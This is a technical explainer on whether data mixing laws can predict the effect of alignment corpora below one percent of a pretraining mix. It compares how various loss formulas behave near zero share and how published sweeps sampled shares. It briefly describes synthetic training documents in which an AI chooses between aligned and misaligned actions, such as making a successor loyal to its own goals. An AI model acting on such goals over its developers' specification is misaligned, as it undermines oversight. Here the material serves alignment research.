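# Predicting the effect of very small safety and alignment corpora from data mixing laws

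## Mixture sweeps, data mixing laws and sources below one percent

A data mixing law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss from the make-up of its training data. Researchers obtain one by training many small models on different mixtures of the same texts and fitting a curve to the results. They then use the curve to choose a mixture for a much larger model. Most of these formulas come from experiments with large sources such as web pages, code and books. Some developers now add text meant to influence how the finished model behaves, and this text often makes up less than one percent of the total. A formula that works well when code is 20% of the mixture may be badly wrong for a corpus of this kind that makes up only 0.1%.

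### Pretraining on several sources

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%, and a loss of 2.2 to about 11%. Researchers measure the loss on text held out of training, because a model can lower its loss on training text by memorising it.

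A source is one body of text in the training data (many papers call it a "domain"). Its share, h, is the fraction of all training tokens it supplies. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, gives the shares for a training run of about 6 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1%, academic PDFs 13.6%, code 6.89%, mathematical web pages 2.56%, research papers in LaTeX 0.86%, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks 0.04%.

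Shares are never negative and sum to one, so the set of all possible mixtures is a simplex. For three sources, this is a triangle whose corners represent training on one source alone and whose sides represent mixtures with one source missing. A mixture with 0.1% alignment text lies very close to the side where alignment text is missing. Because the total is fixed, adding a source reduces the share left for the others. If the new source has share h, the simplest approach is to multiply every other share by 1 − h, which keeps their relative proportions the same.

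### From proxy runs to a prediction

A mixture sweep is a set of training runs that differ only in the shares of their sources. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe the usual workflow, which they used to choose the Olmo 3 mixture. They first train small proxy models, each on a different mixture. Next they fit a formula that predicts the measured results from the shares. Finally they use the formula to find the mixture with the best predicted result, and train on it in the target run, the large run they want to improve. Their proxy models have 30 million parameters and are each trained on 3 billion tokens. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) proxy runs for m sources, so a sweep over seven sources needs at least 24.

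Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, write the fitted law as L_i(h) ≈ f_i(h), where h now stands for the whole list of shares and L_i is the held-out loss on source i. Each source has its own function for a given model size and number of tokens. The published functions differ in shape, but most include a constant for the loss that no mixture can remove. The loss above this constant is the reducible loss, which changing the mixture can affect.

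These formulas have a decent record for their intended purpose. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) used one in *Data Mixing Laws* to pick a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model, which matched a model trained for 48% more steps on the default mixture. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) reports that a law fitted on a few small runs can predict the loss of larger models at shares not in the sweep.

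Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, that a small proxy model only approximates how a large model responds to a mixture, which biases the choice of mixture. The Olmix team checked this by training proxies and 1-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was about 0.90 for 30-million-parameter proxies and 0.73 for 1-million-parameter proxies. That is reassuring about the ranking of whole mixtures, which depends mostly on the large sources. A source at 0.1% hardly affects that ranking, so the correlation could stay just as high even if the prediction for that source were far off.

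### What safety and alignment corpora contain

Much of this text is synthetic, written by other language models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) generated 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. Each document discusses an AI system in a high-stakes situation. In one, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to its own goals. About half the documents show the AI choosing well and explain why it rejected the alternative, while the rest show the bad choice for comparison.

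Other corpora look quite different. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained models on documents about the constitution that sets out the intended values of the company's model Claude, and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained on documents that discuss a model's specification, between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, and educational articles that a language model wrote from those dialogues. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about a tenth of their ordinary documents. The reflections average 53 tokens and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the mix.

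These sources are small because careful writing about how AI systems should behave is scarce. StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, a collection of alignment research written by people, has between 10,000 and 100,000 entries. Even 100,000 entries of 10,000 tokens each would total only 1 billion tokens. Text about AI in general is much more common, and a keyword filter that Tice and colleagues ran over their pretraining data flagged 9.3% of it.

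Developers can repeat a small corpus, within limits. If a source has U unique tokens and makes up a share h of a run of D tokens, it is repeated r = hD/U times. The larger story collection of Kutasov and colleagues has about 12,000 stories and 30 million tokens, so it would have to be repeated about 33 times to make up 0.1% of a run of 1 trillion tokens. The *Olmo 3* team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times, and at seven repetitions the stories would make up only 0.02% of the run. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model sees too little of a source when its share is too small, but overfits to the repeated examples when the share is too large. The paper also notes that earlier mixing laws assume an unlimited supply of every source.

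Synthetic generation eases the shortage but doesn't remove it, because a corpus of fixed size becomes a smaller share of the training data as runs get longer. Tice and colleagues added 5 billion tokens of aligned text to 500 billion tokens of web text, roughly 1%. Matching that share in the Olmo 3 run would take about 60 billion tokens.

The other reason is that every token of alignment text takes the place of one that could have taught the model code or mathematics, and developers choose their mixtures largely for such abilities. Some leave small sources out of the main run. The Olmo 3 report argues that valuable but small sources may have little impact in pretraining and are better kept for midtraining, a shorter, later stage in which the same tokens make up a larger share of the data.

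### Three different predictions

Someone who asks what alignment text will do at 0.1% of the training mixture may mean any of three outcomes, and a formula can predict one of them accurately but not another.

One measure is the loss on held-out text from the small source itself. The added tokens affect this loss directly, and even a small number may lower it noticeably because documents from one generator share a vocabulary, layout and tone. A model can learn these features without learning anything about how an AI should act, so a lower loss shows that the model has learned to predict the corpus but doesn't show whether its behavior will change, which most people adding the corpus want to know.

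A very small source takes so few tokens from the other sources that it should barely change the loss on them. In the standard scaling law that Dai and Zheng start from, the amount of training data D contributes a term B/D^β to the loss. Suppose β is 0.3 and the term is worth 0.2. Taking 10% of the tokens away from the other sources raises the term by about 3%, or 0.006. Taking 0.1% away raises it by about 0.03%, or 0.00006, which is too small to detect against the ordinary variation between runs. A formula that predicts no visible change in this loss will therefore usually look correct, even if it is wrong about the small source.

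This calculation ignores whether the new text directly helps or harms performance on everything else. Tice and colleagues found that average benchmark scores were 2 to 4 percentage points lower in models that had seen the alignment documents, a larger drop than would be expected from displacement alone. They could not afford repeat runs, so some of the drop may be chance.

Safety researchers usually care about behaviour, such as how often a model picks a harmful action, gives in to a jailbreak or deceives a user. Tice and colleagues, for example, report that the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. Loss on a source is a poor guide to such rates. Dai and Zheng remark that it is not obvious how to get from the predicted loss on a source to performance even on ordinary tasks. The Olmix team instead predicts the loss on correct answers to 52 test tasks. This is closer to how models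 are used, but it still measures probabilities on fixed answers to mathematics, code and common-sense questions.

Behaviour also depends on more than each source's share of the mixture. Minder and colleagues gave two models the same reflections, one throughout pretraining and the other only near the end, and the two differed in how well they followed the constitution. The content of the tokens also matters. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on chat transcripts, 3 million tokens of advice about ethical dilemmas did as much good as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that closely resembled the test. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can then weaken or strengthen the effects of pretraining. The evidence on how well those effects survive is mixed, according to the overview of related work in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). A law for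 behaviour would have to be fitted separately, to measurements of behaviour, and would hold only for a particular corpus, training order and post-training recipe.

### How far 0.1% is from 10%

In a target run of 1 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is 1 billion tokens. In a proxy run of 10 billion tokens, the same share is 10 million tokens, or about 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Ye and colleagues trained with batches of 1 million tokens, so a 0.1% share would be about one such document per training step.

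| Share | log₁₀ of the share | Tokens in a 10-billion-token proxy run | Tokens in a 1-trillion-token target run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| 1% | −2 | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | −3 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 0.01% | −4 | 1 million | 100 million |

If every source in a sweep had at least several percent of the tokens in every run, using the fitted formula to predict the effect of a 0.1% share means extrapolating below the tested range. Ye and colleagues offer the intuition that predicting an untried mixture "only involves interpolating among seen mixtures", since shares can only lie between 0 and 1. But in their first sweep, code made up between 25% and 75% of the tokens, so a 0.1% share of code would be far below any they tested.

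How far 0.1% lies outside a sweep from 10% to 90% depends on the scale. On a linear scale, it is 9.9 percentage points below the bottom of the sweep, about a tenth of the whole axis, which looks like a modest extension. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps are equal ratios, going from 10% to 0.1% is a hundredfold change and covers more than twice the distance from 10% to 90%.

The predicted loss at a very small share depends on whether the extrapolation uses a linear or a logarithmic scale for the share. Suppose the loss on the small source falls by 0.07 when its share rises from 10% to 20%. If every percentage point has the same effect, the loss at 0.1% should be about 0.07 higher than at 10%. If every doubling has the same effect, the loss at 0.1% should be about 0.46 higher, because there are between six and seven doublings from 0.1% to 10%. Both assumptions fit the two measurements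 perfectly, but the second predicts an increase almost seven times as large.

Equal gains per doubling of a source's share are unlikely to continue down to very small shares. They would mean an infinite loss at a share of zero, but a model that has never seen the source can still predict its text tolerably well from what it learned elsewhere. So the curve of loss against share has to level off somewhere as the share shrinks. If the curve is smooth near zero, the effect of a very small share is roughly that share multiplied by the slope at zero. There may also be a threshold share below which the source has almost no measurable effect. Runs at 10% and above contain little information about the slope at zero or a possible threshold, so a formula fitted to them gives a prediction at 0.1% that depends mostly on the functional form its designers chose.

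## What each formula predicts as a share approaches zero

Two numbers describe a formula's behaviour near zero. The value at zero, L(0), is the predicted loss on the small source's text when training contains none of it. The slope at zero, L′(0), is the change in loss per unit of share as the first tokens are added. If both are finite, a slope of −10 means that a 0.1% share lowers the loss by about 0.01. The published formulas differ on both numbers. Some predict an infinite loss at zero, some have an infinite slope there, and one has a slope of exactly zero.

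To compare the formulas, let q_j be the share of source j before the small source is added. Adding the small source at share h lowers the share of each other source to (1 − h)q_j. The same letter, such as γ or C, stands for a different constant in each formula.

### Why the loss at zero share is finite

A model that has learned nothing can assign equal probability to each token in its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, its loss is ln 50,000, or about 10.8. A model trained on other text has a much lower loss on alignment documents, because they consist mostly of ordinary grammar, common facts and familiar styles of argument.

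Dai and Zheng's simple model of this treats each source as a list of skills ordered from common to rare, with frequencies that fall off as a power law. All sources share the H most common skills, and each has rare skills of its own. A language model that has learned only the shared skills has a loss on the source of c·H^−b above the irreducible loss, where b describes how quickly the frequencies fall off. If b is 0.4 and the sources share 1,000 skills, H^−b is about 0.06, so the language model has already learned about 94% of what it needs from other text, weighted by frequency. Real sources also share some of their rare skills, but on synthetic data the formula still fitted well when 40% of the rare skills were shared.

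*Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) uses a different formula that also predicts a finite loss at zero share. The formula counts each sample from another source as a fraction τ of a target sample, depending on how much that source helps with the target. These discounted samples still count toward the effective budget when the target's share is zero, so the predicted loss stays finite unless every τ is zero.

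If the loss is finite at h = 0, the formula can't have h alone in a denominator or inside a logarithm. Formulas that meet this condition can still have very different slopes at zero. For example, √h and h² both equal zero at h = 0, but √h is infinitely steep there and h² is flat.

### The exponential law

Ye and colleagues predict the loss on a source as c + k·exp(Σ t_j h_j), where h_j is the share of source j in the mixture and t_j is its coefficient. Let t_s be the coefficient of the small source and t̄ = Σ t_j q_j the average coefficient of the text it displaces. The exponent is then t̄ + (t_s − t̄)h. At h = 0, the predicted loss is c + k·e^t̄ and its slope is k·e^t̄·(t_s − t̄). Both are finite for any values of the coefficients.

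The law predicts a benefit from source s only when t_s is lower than t̄, the average coefficient of the text that s replaces. Because the shares sum to one, adding 5 to every coefficient and dividing k by e^5 leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ye and colleagues read a negative t_j as a sign that source j helps, but the sign of a single coefficient doesn't show this on its own.

A more serious limitation is that every extra percentage point removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. If a 0.1% share removes 31% of the reducible loss, then t_s − t̄ must be about −367, and a 1% share would remove 97%, leaving almost nothing to gain between 10% and 50%. If a sweep does find further gains in that range, the fitted t_s − t̄ can only be a few units in size, and the predicted effect of a 0.1% share is then tiny.

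Ye and colleagues chose this single exponential from four candidates. A close rival, c + Σ k_j·exp(t_j h_j), gave each source its own exponential term. On mixtures held out from the fit, the rival had lower errors for code and web text and a higher error for books, but Ye and colleagues preferred the single exponential because it has fewer constants. The two can behave very differently near zero, because in the rival formula the small source's own term can produce a steep early drop while the other terms account for a slow decline at larger shares.

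*Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that three methods that adjust the mixture during training all assume a linear law within each stage. A linear law has the same slope everywhere, so a 0.1% share has exactly one hundredth of the effect of a 10% share. RegMix has no explicit formula, and Chen and colleagues' survey describes it as a black-box regression. Dai and Zheng ran it with decision trees. A tree predicts the same value for every share below its lowest split, so the predicted effect of the source is exactly zero below the smallest share in the sweep.

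### The additive law

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* proposes

L = E + 1/(Σ C_i h_i^γ_i) + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of model parameters and D the number of training tokens. Let S be the value of the sum when the small source is absent. The value at zero is E + 1/S plus the two scale terms, which is finite as long as at least one other source helps. Near zero, the small source lowers the loss by about C·h^γ/S², where C and γ are its own constants.

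The slope depends on γ:

- If γ is below 1, the slope is minus infinity. The gain from any actual share is still finite, but the gain per token keeps growing as the share shrinks.
- If γ is exactly 1, the slope is finite.
- If γ is above 1, the small source contributes nothing to the slope. The predicted loss even rises slightly at first, because the new text displaces other useful text.

As long as the small source contributes little compared with S, its benefit at a 0.1% share is about 100^−γ times its benefit at 10%. That is a tenth for γ = 0.5, a hundredth for γ = 1 and one ten-thousandth for γ = 2. A modest error in γ therefore matters far more at 0.1% than at any share in a typical sweep.

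The joint law, a more flexible version, also lets the mixture change A and B through weighted sums of the shares. These sums add only a finite amount to the slope, so γ still determines how the slope behaves as a share approaches zero. In the additive version, the mixture only shifts the floor of the loss, as Chen and colleagues note in their survey. The additive version therefore predicts the same benefit from a 0.1% share in a short run as in one a hundred times as long, although the longer run contains a hundred times as much text from the source.

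The exponent also affects whether the best share can be zero. If γ is below 1 and C is positive, the first few tokens always lower the predicted loss, so the optimal share is never exactly zero. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, the additive law, fitted to the loss on a small, high-quality dataset called OpenHermes, gave Wikipedia an optimal share of 0, which the researchers changed to 1% by hand. If the optimum was exactly zero, Wikipedia's fitted γ was at least 1 or its C was zero, but a very small positive share would also round to 0.

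### Formulas that diverge

Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, use

L = (A/h^α)·(B/s^β + C),

where s is the number of training steps and h is the share of the source whose loss the formula predicts. The power of h multiplies the whole loss, including the constant C that remains after unlimited training. For any positive α, the loss goes to infinity as h goes to zero and the slope goes to minus infinity. No other source appears in the formula, so nothing in it can represent what the model learns elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* criticises it on similar grounds, since one source may be very useful for predicting another while a third is useless.

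The loss can diverge slowly enough not to matter for some purposes. If α is 0.05, the loss at 0.1% is 100^0.05, or about 1.26, times the loss at 10%. A loss of 2.5 at a 10% share would reach 10.8, the loss from uniform guessing, only when the share fell to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The formula could therefore be accurate at 0.1%, and Ge and colleagues tested shares as low as 0.07%, though they warn that its validity under extreme conditions is "not guaranteed". But a developer deciding whether to add a source needs to know the difference between the loss at zero and the loss at 0.1%, which is infinite under this formula.

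Dai and Zheng offer two formulas with opposite limits. The simpler one assumes that a model has room for a limited number of skills and learns those that reduce its training loss most. The value of learning the first skill that only the small source needs is h·c·b·H^(−b−1), which is proportional to the share h. Let λ be the value of the least useful skill that the model has room for. If h is below the threshold λ·H^(b+1)/(c·b), the model fills all its remaining room with skills from other sources, so its loss on the small source stays at c·H^−b plus a constant and the slope is exactly zero.

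The paper also gives a shortcut that avoids solving the full allocation problem, but it assumes that the model learns many more skills from each source than there are shared skills. The shortcut is a reasonable approximation at large shares. When h is small, it makes the loss vary as h^(−b/(b+1)), so the loss goes to infinity and its curve becomes infinitely steep as h approaches zero, whereas the full solution gives a flat curve there.

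Their more complete formula adds a term A/(D·h)^a for the imprecision of skills that the model has seen only a few times. This term also goes to infinity as the share approaches zero. When fitting formulas with such a term, Dai and Zheng left out runs with a zero share to avoid dividing by zero, although only those runs directly measure the value at zero.

### Shifted powers and effective data

Que, Liu and colleagues, in *D-CPT Law*, studied continual pretraining, in which an already trained model trains further on a mixture of general text and one specialised source. Their formula is

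L = E + A/N^α + B·h^η/D^β + C/(h + ε)^γ.

Que and colleagues wanted a power of the share because the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly as the share grows. A plain power would go to infinity at zero, so they added a positive constant ε to the share and fitted it along with the other parameters. At a share of zero, the predicted loss is E + A/N^α + C/ε^γ and its slope is −γC/ε^(γ+1). The term with B doesn't contribute to the slope because they require η to be greater than 1.

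The formula includes ε for numerical stability, but its value strongly influences the predicted effect of a very small source. Reported values are typically near 0.1. At that value, a 0.1% share raises h + ε only from 0.1 to 0.101, and if γ is 0.4, the last term of the formula falls by 0.4%. If ε were 0.001, the same share would double h + ε and the term would fall by 24%.

The formula is also odd when the share is exactly zero, because the term with B vanishes and the loss no longer depends on D. A model trained from scratch on web text should keep getting better at predicting alignment text as it trains on more web text, even without the alignment corpus.

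Sedova and colleagues instead convert the whole mixture into an effective amount of data,

D_eff = (1 − h)D + τ·D_T,

and predict the loss as E + A/D_eff^α + γh. Here D_T is the number of tokens from the small source, discounted for repetition, and τ is the value of one such token measured in tokens of generic text. The last term is a linear penalty on large shares. When there is little repetition, D_T is close to hD and the effective data is close to D·(1 + (τ − 1)h), which is linear in h.

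Sedova and colleagues state the law only for runs that use the whole small source at least once. For a corpus of fixed size, a low enough share always breaks this condition. A corpus of 1 billion tokens completes one pass in a 500-billion-token run at a share of 0.2%, so a share of 0.1% falls outside the stated range. Below one pass, every token is new, so the natural extension is D_T = hD. At a share of zero, the extended law has a value of E + A/D^α and a slope of γ − α(τ − 1)A/D^α, both finite.

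The medical imaging formula has almost the same shape. If all other sources have the same τ, the reducible loss is proportional to (1 + Bh)^−β, with B = 1/τ − 1. Apart from its linear penalty, Sedova and colleagues' formula has the same factor, with B = τ − 1. A law for forgetting during fine-tuning contains a similar factor, 1 + Bp. In each case, B measures how much more a token of the small source is worth than a token of other text. If B is 1,500, the curve bends at a share of around 1/1,500, or 0.07%, far below the range of most sweeps.

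| Law | Value at zero share | Slope at zero share | What controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential law | c + k·e^t̄ | k·e^t̄·(t_s − t̄) | the difference t_s − t̄ |
| Additive law | E + 1/S + scale terms | −∞ if γ < 1, finite if γ = 1, no contribution from the source if γ > 1 | the source's exponent γ |
| BiMix | infinite | −∞ | the exponent α |
| Capacity law | c·H^−b + E | zero up to a threshold share | the number of shared skills H and the model's capacity |
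| Capacity law with noise term | infinite | −∞ | the exponent a |
| D-CPT law | E + A/N^α + C/ε^γ | −γC/ε^(γ+1) | the shift ε |
| Effective-data law, extended below one pass | E + A/D^α | γ − α(τ − 1)A/D^α | the relative token value τ |
| Transfer-aware law, one τ for all other sources | E + C/(τD)^β | −β(1/τ − 1)·C/(τD)^β | the transfer fraction τ |

### Optimisers that cannot add a missing source

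To find the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* uses mirror descent, which repeatedly replaces each share by

h_i·exp(−η·∂L/∂h_i)

and then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. Here η is a step size. The multiplication keeps every share non-negative, but it also means that a share of exactly zero stays at zero forever. The search can't add a missing source even if the formula predicts a huge benefit from the first tokens.

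Chen and colleagues show in *Aioli* that Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE, which all adjust the shares while a model is training, use the same kind of update, which multiplies each share by an exponential factor. A source that starts with a share of zero therefore stays at zero, and one that starts with a tiny share can take a long time to grow. For a source to go from one in a million to one in a thousand, its exponents must add up to ln 1,000, or about 6.9, more than the average source's.

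A positive share can shrink towards zero but never reach it, so the optimiser will never recommend leaving a source out entirely. Anyone using such an optimiser for a small source should start the source at a positive share and separately compute the predicted loss without it. That comparison is meaningless for formulas that diverge at zero.

### A perfect fit that misses almost the whole effect

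A constructed example shows that a formula can fit well and still be badly wrong at zero share. Suppose the true reducible loss on a small source with share h is (1 + 1500h)^−0.4. This is the effective-data shape with B = 1,500, so each token of the source helps predict that source about as much as 1,500 tokens of other text. The loss is 1 at zero share and 0.693 at 0.1%.

Suppose a sweep with no measurement noise gives reducible losses of 0.1344, 0.0868 and 0.0708 at shares of 10%, 30% and 50%. An exponential c + k·exp(th) has three constants, so it can fit all three points exactly. The loss drops by 0.0476 between 10% and 30%, and by 0.0160 between 30% and 50%. For an exponential, the second drop divided by the first must equal exp(0.2t), which gives t = −5.453, and then k = 0.1238 and c = 0.0627.

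At a share of zero, this curve predicts a loss of c + k, or 0.186, but the true loss is 1. It predicts a gain of 0.0007 from the first 0.1%, while the true gain is 0.307, more than 450 times as large. By a 10% share, the true loss has fallen 87% from its starting value, and the sweep measures only the decline after that point.

An ordinary test on held-out mixtures would probably not reveal the problem. At a share of 20%, the exponential predicts 0.1042 and the true value is 0.1020. If the irreducible loss is 2, the error is about 0.1% of the total loss, which most researchers would consider an excellent fit.

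Other formulas fit the same three points and give completely different answers at zero:

| Curve | Predicted loss at zero | Predicted loss at 0.1% | Gain from the first 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Exponential | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.0007 |
| Shifted power plus a constant, with ε fixed at 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.0019 |
| Additive form with no constant, other sources' contribution held fixed | 13.3 | 0.81 | 12.5 |
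| Plain power of h | infinite | 0.84 | infinite |

The first three fitted curves pass exactly through the points. The plain power has only two constants, so it passes exactly through only the points at 10% and 50%. It misses the point at 30% by 0.00003, which is far less than the ordinary variation between training runs. The data therefore can't show whether the loss at a share of zero is 1, 13 or infinite.

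At 0.1%, the two curves with absurd values at zero come much closer to the true curve than the two with sensible-looking values. This happens because the curve in the example is steep, so the result is no reason to prefer those two formulas in general. If the true curve were exponential, a plain power would greatly overstate the effect of the first tokens. The true curve here is a shifted power with ε = 1/1500, so a fit with ε free and no added constant would recover it exactly from perfect data. With real data, the fit would have to detect differences of a few hundred-thousandths in the loss.

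### How closely rival formulas fit real runs

Published comparisons show the same problem with real models. Que and colleagues fitted five formulas to continual pretraining runs with three model sizes and six specialised sources (code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine). They mixed each source with general text in nine proportions, and the smallest above zero was 10%. They also refitted each formula to seven of the nine proportions and tested it on the other two, for all 36 possible pairs. The table gives the average error in predicting the loss on the specialised source. Errors are measured by Huber loss, which resembles squared error but gives less weight to outliers, so only values in the same column are comparable.

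| Terms for the mixture and the number of tokens | Fitted constants | Error, all proportions fitted | Error, held-out proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/D^β + C/(h + ε)^γ | 8 | 0.0169 | 0.00679 |
| (B/D^β + C/(h + ε)^γ)^η | 9 | 0.0166 | 0.00695 |
| B·h^η/D^β + C/(h + ε)^γ (the chosen law) | 9 | 0.0157 | 0.00673 |
| B·b^h/D^β + C/c^h (exponential) | 8 | 0.0160 | 0.00670 |
| B/(hD + (1 − h)σ)^β | 6 | 0.0438 | 0.0256 |

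By this measure, the exponential does almost as well as the chosen law when both are fitted to all the proportions, and very slightly better on held-out proportions. But the chosen law has the higher R², the fraction of the variation that a formula explains, on held-out proportions (0.972 against 0.958). The ranking also varies between sources. When both are fitted to all the proportions, the exponential has a lower error than the chosen law for mathematics and chemistry, and a higher error for music.

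The fit does rule out some formulas. The last one in the table, which counts general text as a constant fraction σ/D of the data for a given run length, has more than twice the error of the others. It resembles the effective-data formulas, but the models here had already completed a full pretraining run, so their loss at zero share depended on much more than the tokens in the new mixture.

Besides accuracy, Que and colleagues required their formula to work for every share from 0 to 1, to predict a lower loss for larger shares, to make additional tokens more useful at larger shares, and to reduce to a standard scaling law when the share is fixed. Two other formulas that meet these requirements had errors of 0.0160 and 0.0164, close to the chosen formula's 0.0157. The requirements restrict the general shape of the curve but do not determine the size of its slope at zero. Que and colleagues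 also note that different starting values for the fitting procedure can lead to very different constants, which is a particular worry for ε.

Other teams' comparisons gave similar results. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* fitted several formulas to 25 mixtures for a 200-million-parameter model and tested them on 59 others. Depending on the source, the average error was 0.12% to 0.19% for the additive law and 0.21% to 0.44% for Ye and colleagues' exponential. The additive law was consistently more accurate, but both errors were small. A simpler formula, which replaces the reciprocal with (Σ C_i h_i)^γ, normally has a finite slope at zero. Its average error was higher than the additive law's for language models (1.70% against 1.39%) and lower for vision models (2.31% against 2.55%).

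Dai and Zheng compared formulas on 64 models with 1 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 sources. Their capacity law, which is flat near zero, had an average relative error of 2.06%, and the additive law had an error of 2.21%. Adding a noise term to the capacity law reduced its error to 1.53% but made the predicted loss infinite at zero. The most accurate formula in the comparison therefore has an impossible limit, which can't be detected from its fit. The ranking also depends on the error measure. BiMix has a lower relative error than the exponential (2.96% against 6.99%) but a higher absolute error (0.144 against 0.059).

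All these scores average over many runs, most of them far from zero share, so a formula can score well overall and still fail near zero. Que and colleagues found that their own law, which predicts that loss never rises with more training, failed when general text made up 5% or less of the mixture. Loss on general text then rose as training continued. The threshold below which this happened was between 0 and 10% for all six specialised sources. They considered predictions below it meaningless for their purposes, since developers in their setting rarely want so little general text. The loss probably rose because the models were forgetting general text they had learned before the new training began. A model trained from scratch has no earlier knowledge of an alignment corpus to forget, so it may not show the same threshold.

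## Where published sweeps placed their runs, and how that biases predictions near zero

The sweeps used to fit the published formulas differ widely in how close to zero they sampled. Four of the sweeps in this table tested no share between zero and 10%, while two others tested shares as low as about 0.1%.

| Sweep | Sources | Mixtures | Smallest share above zero | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
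| Ye and colleagues, code and web text | 2 | 5 | 25% | no test on new mixtures |
| Ye and colleagues, code, books and web text | 3 | 32 | 12.5% | mean absolute error of 0.007 to 0.037, by source, on 8 held-out mixtures |
| Ye and colleagues, RedPajama | 7 | 40 | depends on the number of halvings | predictions below the actual losses of a larger model |
| Que and colleagues | 2 | 9 | 10% | Huber loss of 0.0067 on held-out mixtures |
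| *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, language models | 7 | 20 to 60 per model size | 10% | 0.31% to 4.45%, by source, on a larger model |
| RegMix runs, analysed by Dai and Zheng | 17 | 64 | random | 1.5% to 7.0%, by formula, on held-out mixtures |
| Ge and colleagues, the Pile | 22 | 6 | 0.07% | R² of 0.79 to 0.997, by source, on 2 held-out mixtures |
| Sedova and colleagues, German and English | 2 | 19 to 27 per model and corpus size | about 0.1% | weighted R² of 0.95 on the second half of training |

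### Sweeps that stop at 10% or more

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* gives 0.1 as the minimum share for each source in its grid. With seven sources, the minimums take up 70% of the tokens, so no source can exceed 40%. The law was therefore fitted only to shares between 10% and 40%. Its recommendation to leave Wikipedia out of the mixture for OpenHermes was an extrapolation below the grid, as was the 1% that the researchers chose by hand.

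The number of data points in such a fit can overstate how well it covers the simplex. The researchers recorded the loss at many points during each run, so one of their fits for models of text and images used 1,062 measurements from about 127 runs. The extra measurements help determine the effect of training length but add no new shares. The researchers also report that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough for an accurate fit. They tested this on other mixtures from the same sweep, so the result doesn't apply to shares outside the grid.

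Ye and colleagues' three-source sweep included runs with a source missing. Each source's share was a multiple of 12.5%, from 0% to 100%, which allows 45 mixtures, and they kept the 32 that did not use up all the text of any source. Such a sweep measures the loss at zero directly, which removes the worst uncertainty described in the previous section, but it has no runs between zero and 12.5%. If the loss keeps falling across that gap and each extra token helps less than the one before, a 0.1% share could produce anything from 0.8% of the drop across the gap to nearly all of it.

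Their RedPajama sweep used a design better suited to small shares. They started each source at the largest share its supply of text allowed and halved it repeatedly, down to a preset minimum. Starting from 50%, six halvings give 0.78% and nine give 0.098%. The design works less well for an alignment corpus, because it takes the sources in order of how much text is available and gives the last one whatever share is left. An alignment corpus would normally come last, so its shares would not follow the halving pattern.

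Ye and colleagues trained models on 40 mixtures, fitted their law to different groups of 20, and kept the group whose law had the lowest error on all 40. This is a sensible way to find a law that works well on average, but the winning group's error is likely to be too optimistic, because the 40 include the 20 used for the fit and the researchers chose the group for its low error. They also limited mixtures with a missing source to about a quarter of the sample, because these would otherwise have been the majority.

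### Sweeps that reach below 1%

Ge and colleagues come closest to testing a law on new shares below 1%. They trained models on six mixtures of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, then fitted their law to four of the mixtures and predicted the losses on the other two. Only four of the 88 shares in the fitted mixtures are below 1%, three for a set of mathematics problems and one for film subtitles. In the two test mixtures, 16 of 44 shares are below 1%.

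The law therefore had to extrapolate for several sources. Philosophy papers made up 3.9% to 9.4% of the fitted mixtures but 0.32% of one test mixture, a twelfth of the lowest fitted share. Enron emails made up 2.3% to 7.2% of the fitted mixtures and 0.29% of the same test mixture.

The average R² of 0.97 on the test mixtures is encouraging but less strict than it looks, because Ge and colleagues calculated it for each source over the course of training. It therefore compares the prediction errors with the total fall in loss. If a source's loss typically varies by 5% around its average over the run, an R² of 0.97 allows a typical error of about 0.9%, or 0.02 for a loss of 2.5. On the same assumptions, the worst source's R² of 0.79 allows an error of about 0.06. The paper doesn't name that source, so we can't tell whether it had a tiny share.

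The paper's headline error of less than 0.2% comes from an easier test, in which Ge and colleagues fitted the law to the earlier part of a set of runs and predicted the final loss of the same runs. The result shows that the law describes the effect of further training well, but the test used the same shares as the fit.

The German and English sweep of Sedova and colleagues probably contains many more runs below 1%. They chose shares that gave from less than one repetition to more than 30 where feasible, with more runs at the low end. The largest model in this sweep trained on about 54 billion tokens, so one repetition of a German corpus of 50 million tokens is a 0.09% share, and 20 repetitions are 1.9%. Any run of that model with fewer than about 11 repetitions of that corpus would be below 1%.

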